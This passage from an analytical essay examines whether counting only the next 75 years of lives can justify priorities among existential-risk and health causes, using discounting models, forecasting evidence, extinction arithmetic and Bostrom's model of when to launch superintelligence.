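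Since the launch, the fund has separated two reasons for giving later effects less weight. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a "wash-out" factor, for effects that fade or a future smaller than expected, and a cluelessness factor, for doubt about whether the effects will be good or bad.

Advanced AI also makes the benefits of other work less certain, even within a few decades. At launch, Rethink Priorities cut the scores of funds that don't work on AI by 40% to allow for the chance that AI would undo their achievements. Marcus Davis settled on that figure after informally asking several people, some of them at AI companies. If we apply the same cut to bednets but not to AI safety, the break-even price rises from $3.15 billion to about $5.3 billion.

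Davis found that raising the reduction to 90% moved little of the fund's money to AI safety and lowered total funding for catastrophic risks, probably because the reduction also applied to biosecurity and nuclear weapons. The current method gives each fund its own multiplier, which can be above 1 if AI is likely to make the fund's work more effective, and accounts for extinction separately.

The model allocates money $2 million at a time and lowers a fund's score as the fund receives more, so a cause can be the best use of the first million dollars but not of the next hundred million. According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, no split is therefore ideal for every budget.

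### Extinction and near-extinction

On a short horizon, Parfit would be wrong that the last 1% of deaths are a greater loss than the first 99%. Immediate extinction would destroy 733 billion life-years by the end of 2100. A war that kills 99% of people would leave about 82 million survivors, and even if their number grew by 2% a year, they and their descendants would live about 14 billion life-years by then. The war is therefore 98% as bad as extinction. If we count a billion years and the survivors recover within 5,000 years, extinction is at least 200,000 times as bad as the war.

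A donor with a short horizon should therefore prefer to prevent the lesser war if a given sum reduces its probability by even 2% more than it reduces the probability of extinction. Disasters that kill far fewer people can matter as much in total if they are common enough. For example, if disasters that kill 800 million people are ten times as likely as those that kill eight billion, both cause the same expected number of deaths.

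Lifland's figures show how this could move money between causes. Lifland assumes a 40% chance of nuclear war in the next century and five billion deaths if it happens, so the expected toll is two billion. Ord's 10% risk from AI gives 800 million expected deaths, and his 3% risk from engineered pandemics gives 240 million. But the 40% covers nuclear wars of any size, while five billion is the average toll of a full-scale one. If we use Ord's 5% for a full-scale war, the expected toll falls to 250 million and AI is again the greatest danger of the three.

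The cost of prevention is just as uncertain. Lifland gets $1,250 per life by assuming that $25 billion would remove 1% of the nuclear risk, while the $1,000 figure for biosecurity implies that $2.4 billion would remove 1% of the pandemic risk. If $2.4 billion would also remove 1% of the nuclear risk, saving a life by preventing nuclear war would cost about $120, less than a third of Lifland's figure for AI safety.

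In practice, the two aims often coincide when extinction would begin with a smaller disaster. The probability of extinction is then

P(disaster) × P(extinction, given the disaster).

Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening. If it happens, it kills half of humanity, and in 1% of those cases it goes on to kill everyone. Halving either probability reduces extinction risk by 0.05 percentage points, but halving the chance of the disaster also halves the risk of losing half of humanity. If the population doesn't recover before 2101, this saves about 18.5 billion expected life-years, while halving the chance that the disaster kills everyone saves only about 180 million. Measures that stop a pandemic early or make nuclear war less likely therefore both reduce extinction risk and save many lives this century. So does AI safety work if a hostile AI would kill either nearly everyone or hardly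 anyone.

Measures that help only after most people have died do little on a short horizon, but they could be worth far more if the far future counts. For example, a refuge might let 10,000 people survive an otherwise complete extinction. If humanity has a 1% chance of needing it, the refuge would save at most 7,500 life-years by 2100 in expectation, which bednets could save for $625,000. If the survivors could rebuild and humanity then had 10^16 lives ahead of it, the refuge would be worth 10^14 lives.

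## Can stopping the count at 75 years be justified?

Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of needing a refuge that would let 10,000 people survive. The refuge is worth at most 7,500 expected life-years if the count stops in 2100, but 10^14 expected lives if the count continues and the survivors have 10^16 descendants. Anyone who stops at 2100 therefore needs a reason. One possible reason is that later lives matter less. Another is that nobody can predict what our acts will do so far ahead. A third is that governments might have to rely on reasons that citizens share. Finally, the cut-off might be used to show that a conclusion doesn't depend on the far future. Someone who uses it this way can think that later lives matter as much as ours and treat the 75-year figure as a lower bound.

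### Do later lives matter less?

Pure time preference is economists' term for caring less about a benefit just because it comes later. In 1928 Frank Ramsey, who founded the modern theory of discounting, called it "ethically indefensible", and many moral philosophers still agree. Beard and Kaczmarek defend it in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. A parent can care more about their own child without thinking that the child is worth more than a stranger, and Beard and Kaczmarek think we can likewise care less about later people without thinking that their lives are worth less. Their reasons for this partiality are that later generations will probably be richer than we are, that they will be more distantly related to us, and that many of them will exist only if we make certain choices.

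Beard and Kaczmarek's main argument starts from the fact that we can help later people but they can't help us. Suppose an accident traps miners in two shafts, A and B, and the only tunnel between them leads from A to B. Miners in A can rescue people in either shaft, while miners in B can rescue only people in B. If every rescuer treated all the trapped miners alike, those in B would get more help. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that rescuers in A should give priority to people in A, and that people alive now should likewise give priority to one another, because nobody else can help them.

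This argument is weakest in the case of extinction. People in 2150 can look after themselves only if humanity still exists then, and only people alive before 2150 can ensure that. Beard and Kaczmarek also leave open what we should do if we knew that later people would fail to help one another. They think that time preference hardly weakens the case for preventing extinction, and that it mainly reduces our duty to make the distant future slightly better.

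Whether discounting is also compatible with the astronomical value thesis depends on the rate, and they don't propose one. At 1% a year, a future with ten billion people at a time is worth 10^12 life-years however long it lasts, only about 1.4 times the 7.3 × 10^11 at stake before 2101. Putting nine tenths of the weight on the next 75 years requires a rate of about 3%, at which one death today counts for more than three million deaths in 500 years. None of the four considerations supports a difference that large. They also don't support a sudden drop to zero after 2100, since people in 2101 will be about as rich, and about as closely related to us, as people in 2100.

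Beard and Kaczmarek also quote the economist Kenneth Arrow, who imagined an investment that would yield a small benefit to every later generation for ever. Without time preference, almost any sacrifice by the first generation would be worth making, which Arrow called "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". But this is a reason to limit what the present generation has to give up, and such a limit is compatible with counting every later life in full when two measures require the same sacrifice.

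### Can anyone predict that far ahead?

Tarsney observes in *Can we predictably improve the far future?* that it is very hard to find anyone who made an accurate and non-trivial prediction about events more than a century away. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, points out that long-range forecasts are also especially likely to be worded too vaguely to judge. Some precise forecasts did well, such as one from 1980 that put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 3% too high. But population changes slowly and is easier to predict than most things.

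In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) chose to study things that seldom change, and scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national boundaries. How quickly forecasting skill declines therefore depends on the subject. The longest forecasts covered only a third of 75 years, so a cut-off based on evidence of forecasting skill would come much sooner.

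Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* estimates how quickly we should lose confidence in predicted benefits. It uses a model from Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, in which a forecast is a noisy signal that we should combine with what we believed beforehand. If we began by expecting no effect, the share of the predicted benefit we should still believe in after t years is

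V/(V + n(t)),

where V is the variance of our initial beliefs (a measure of their spread) and n(t) is the variance of the forecast's errors. The data come from eight randomised trials of such things as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy in poor countries. A statistical method predicted the results up to 20 years ahead, and the researcher compared the predictions with what happened. V was 0.054, and n(t) grew by about 0.0009 a year.

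If errors keep growing at this rate, we should expect 10% of the predicted benefit after 561 years and 1% after 6,168 years. After 75 years we should still expect about 45%, so this model doesn't justify a cutoff there. If a measure is predicted to produce the same benefit every year for a million years, these weights make it worth about 600 years of certain benefit, and only 49 of those come from the first 75 years.

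The estimate is fragile, however. The growth in errors was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Rethink Priorities also tried a version in which errors grow faster and faster, and the share then falls to 10% after 68 years. In that version, a benefit that lasts forever is worth only 38 years of certain benefit, and nearly two thirds of that value comes from the first 75 years. Stopping at year 75 would then be a tolerable approximation, but twenty years of data are too few to determine which version is right.

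Extinction also differs from a cash grant because it is permanent. To predict what a grant will achieve in 2150, we have to know whether its effects will fade, but if humanity goes extinct in 2050, we can be certain that nobody will be alive in 2150. We can't predict whether humanity would otherwise have survived until then, or whether those lives would have been good. We can account for the first uncertainty by multiplying by the probability of survival, but the second leads to the problem of cluelessness, which doesn't begin at any particular date.

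### Reasons that citizens share

People who disagree about the value of future generations can agree that they don't want to die in a pandemic. This makes a short count attractive to governments, which spend everyone's money, and a short count also avoids the extreme sacrifices that Shulman and Thornley fear. But this agreement doesn't support any particular cutoff date. Some citizens think it is no loss if people who would have been born before 2101 are never born. Others care about what happens long after 2100, and governments already plan nuclear waste storage centuries ahead. If a government may count only what nearly all voters care about, it will probably have to leave out most foreigners as well.

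The principle therefore supports starting with the safety of living citizens, as ordinary cost-benefit analysis does, and then adding whatever they are willing to pay for the sake of later generations. It doesn't apply to private donors, who don't need anyone else's agreement.

A more demanding version, central to the moral theory called contractualism, requires us to justify our choices to each person they affect. According to Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, this theory favours the most reliable health programmes over work on existential risk, even if that work has a higher expected value. Someone who adopts a short horizon because they want to justify their choices to individuals might therefore not end up working to prevent extinction at all.

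### What a lower bound can establish

The best reason to stop at 75 years is that a conclusion with fewer premises is harder to reject. If a measure is worth its cost on the next 75 years alone, critics of space settlement, digital minds and the time of perils hypothesis can still accept it. Any other period would serve as well if it were short enough that few people disputed the figures.

A lower bound can justify accepting a measure but not rejecting one. If a refuge costs $10 million and its benefits before 2101 are worth $625,000, we still don't know whether a longtermist should build it. Lower bounds also can't rank two measures, because one might save more life-years this century and the other far more afterwards, so extending the count would reverse their order.

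The 75-year figure is a lower bound only if the expected value of the future after 2100 is not negative. If it is negative, the value of preventing extinction is smaller than the 75-year figure and may be negative too. Someone who is unsure about this can still use the figure, but only as an estimate of the benefits through 2100.

### Year 75, year 76 and a moving horizon

Any cut-off treats neighbouring years very differently. Suppose a catastrophe kills all 10.2 billion people one day before the end of 2100. Because only one day of the count remains, the counted loss is about 28 million life-years, no more than if 470,000 young children who each had 60 years left died today. If the catastrophe happened a day later, the counted loss would be zero.

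Laws also draw arbitrary lines, such as the voting age. These lines are defensible when a gradual rule would be hard to apply and their exact position matters little. Moving the horizon from 75 years to 74 changes the value of preventing an immediate extinction by only about 1.4%, so the choice of year is harmless in that case. But an arbitrary cutoff is a serious fault when the danger lies close to the 75-year mark.

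A discount for the chance of extinction has no such line. The *Stern Review* used 0.1% a year for this purpose. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that the rate should include only background risk, because we have to count the risk that a decision would change as one of its costs or benefits. The table compares the cut-off with several constant rates, for a population of constant size:

| Rule | Weight of year 75 | Weight of year 76 | Total weight, in full years | Share from the first 75 years |
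|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after 75 years | 100% | 0% | 75 | 100% |
| 0.1% a year | 92.8% | 92.7% | 1,000 | 7% |
| 1% a year | 47.2% | 46.8% | 100 | 53% |
| 3% a year | 10.5% | 10.2% | 33 | 89% |

Only the 3% rate divides the weight in nearly the same way as the cut-off, and as an estimate of annual extinction risk it implies that humanity has a 5% chance of surviving the next hundred years. Even someone that pessimistic would have to be sure of the rate to justify the cut-off, because giving just 1% credence to a risk of one in a million a year would add about 10,000 years to the total.

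A horizon also causes problems whether it stays fixed or moves forward with time. If it always falls at the end of 2100, people in 2095 will have only five years left to count and almost no reason to prevent extinction. If it is always 75 years away, people can reverse their decisions without learning anything new.

A 75-year horizon can make someone reverse a decision just because time has passed. An example from the philosopher Harry Lloyd, which Beard and Kaczmarek discuss, shows this if we change its dates. Betty is trapped in a bunker and can disarm only one of two missiles. Suppose one will kill 5,000 people in 70 years and the other will kill 6,000 in 80 years. With a 75-year horizon, only the earlier attack counts today, so Betty decides to disarm that missile. Five years later both attacks count, and she should switch to the other one. If she instead discounted future deaths at a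 constant 1% a year, the 6,000 later deaths would always count as much as about 5,430 earlier ones, so she would choose to save the 6,000 from the start and never change her mind.

A moving horizon can also make people put something off for ever. A project that takes 80 years to produce any benefit is worthless on a 75-year count, whichever year the count starts. Bostrom describes a similar pattern in decisions about when to launch a dangerous technology. A swimmer who hates cold water may keep putting off getting in. A society can do the same even if nobody in it is inconsistent, because each new group of decision-makers may have its own reasons for waiting another few decades.

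### How unlikely would the far future have to be?

Suppose a measure lowers the probability of immediate extinction by d. The 733 billion life-years before 2101 amount to about 10^10 lives, so the measure is worth d × 10^10 lives on the short count. If p is the probability that a humanity saved from extinction goes on to have F further lives after 2100, the measure is worth another d × p × F lives later. The later benefit is larger whenever

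p > 10^10/F.

The change in risk has cancelled out, so the threshold is the same for a ten-dollar donation and a national programme.

| Lives after 2100 | Probability at which they outweigh the next 75 years |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10^10 (roughly the depopulation path of Geruso and Spears) | 50% |
| 10^14 (Greaves and MacAskill, restricted) | 10^-4 |
| 10^16 (Bostrom, Earth only) | 10^-6 |
| 10^24 (Greaves and MacAskill, main) | 10^-14 |

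Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10^24 is already an average over many scenarios, so the 10^-14 in that row is the number we would have to multiply it by before the next 75 years mattered more.

Anyone who defends the cut-off as a good approximation to the whole value of survival must therefore be extremely confident that a vast future won't happen. Thorstad doubts that the time of perils hypothesis deserves a probability of even 10^-5, but 10^-5 is ten times the threshold for a future of 10^16 lives. That future would be negligible at a probability of 10^-15. On the depopulation path, the cut-off leaves out at most about two thirds of the total, so no astronomical value is lost.

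One can also accept a higher probability and give later lives less weight. With a 1% chance of 10^16 lives, the next 75 years outweigh everything after them only if each later life counts for less than one ten-thousandth of a present one. Hardly anyone defends that ratio for a child born in 2101. Defenders of the cut-off would do better to say they are setting the far future aside than to claim its value is too small to matter.

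### Lasting changes that kill nobody

The cut-off also leaves out changes in values and institutions that begin this century and last for a very long time. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that such changes can matter as much as survival. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. If an act changes these to P′ and K′, it changes the total value by

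(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K).

The first term is the gain from making a catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if there is no catastrophe. Raising K by 0.1% is therefore worth about as much as cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

In one example, the two terms conflict. Terrorists with biological weapons have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity this century, and a strong world government would remove that risk. But it would also permanently reduce diversity and freedom, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. The government would raise the total by 1% of K and lower it by 5%, so it would do more harm than good.

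If the loss starts at once, a 75-year count can give the same answer, as long as it measures the quality of people's lives as well as their length. If the attacks could come at any time before 2101, preventing them saves about 3.8 billion expected life-years, while a 5% loss of quality is equivalent to losing about 37 billion. But if the government is benign until 2100 and becomes oppressive later, all of the benefit and none of the harm falls inside the window, and the short count favours a policy that a longtermist should reject.

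MacAskill and Assadi describe two ways institutions could become permanent. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. People could instruct such systems to enforce a constitution, and the systems could keep exact copies of themselves to prevent their goals from changing. The other is the division of space. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, the groups that first settle the galaxy may keep their shares indefinitely. A dictator who could otherwise hold power for only a few decades might keep it forever if AGI arrives in that time.

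Some people think that survival is nearly all that matters because any civilisation that avoids catastrophe will eventually become almost as good as possible. MacAskill and Assadi reply that different groups may control different parts of space and use them well or badly, so the future could have any value in between. They recommend measures such as treaties that expire unless governments renew them, and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space.

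They think a permanent settlement of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction. That is a judgement about technology nobody has built, and no institution has lasted even 100,000 years. It is also harder to know which treaty will improve the distant future than to know that extinction would end it. These doubts justify a heavy discount, but stopping the count at 75 years gives any effect after 2100 zero weight, even when people can predict whether it will be good or bad.

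### When a short count favours taking the risk

Leaving out later generations doesn't always make people more cautious. Bostrom's working paper on superintelligence, which counts only existing people, compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might prevent most of those deaths. In his simplest model, a risk of up to 97% is acceptable if AI raises life expectancy to 1,400 years, and a risk of up to 33% is still acceptable if it adds only 20 years to people's lives.

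If society can also wait while researchers make the AI safer, the question becomes when to launch it. Let m be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and r the rate at which research reduces the risk of extinction. To maximise the expected lifespan of existing people, society should launch when the risk has fallen to

(m − m₁)/(m + r).

Until then, another year of research saves more expected years of life than people lose to ordinary deaths. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's figures imply waiting only eight months and launching at a risk of 19%. Discounting later years of life at 3% a year extends the wait to about two and a half years, because the benefits of a long life come late.

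The short wait depends on a questionable death rate. Bostrom turns a remaining life expectancy of 40 years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean over 200 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million, or about 0.75%, which agrees with the 0.8% that Beard and Kaczmarek give for 2021. When the choice is whether to wait another year, what matters is how many people will die in that year:

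| What the count includes | Yearly loss from waiting | Risk at launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| Existing people, at the actual death rate | 0.75% | 6% | 11 years |
| A vast future, with other dangers that AI would end | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |

(The 11 years is slightly too long, because today's population will age and its death rate will rise. The last row supposes that other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, and that safe superintelligence would remove it.)

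Correcting the death rate makes existing people much more patient, but accepting a 6% chance of extinction would still be best for them. Someone who counts a vast future would wait until the risk was below 1%. On Bostrom's cautious figure of 10^16 future lives, reducing the risk by those five percentage points would save about 5 × 10^14 lives in expectation.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. In the forum version of the paper, he adds that he set aside how to minimise existential risk, and that other important factors would affect the best timing. His models also favour moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing briefly before using it widely, since researchers can learn most about a system's safety once they have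 it.

The 75-year count includes people born before 2101, so it gives more weight to survival than Bostrom's count does. It still leaves out nearly everyone who would lose from launching a risky technology early. This omission only understates the benefit of an asteroid survey, but it can change which choice looks best when a technology offers the living much longer lives at some risk to everyone.
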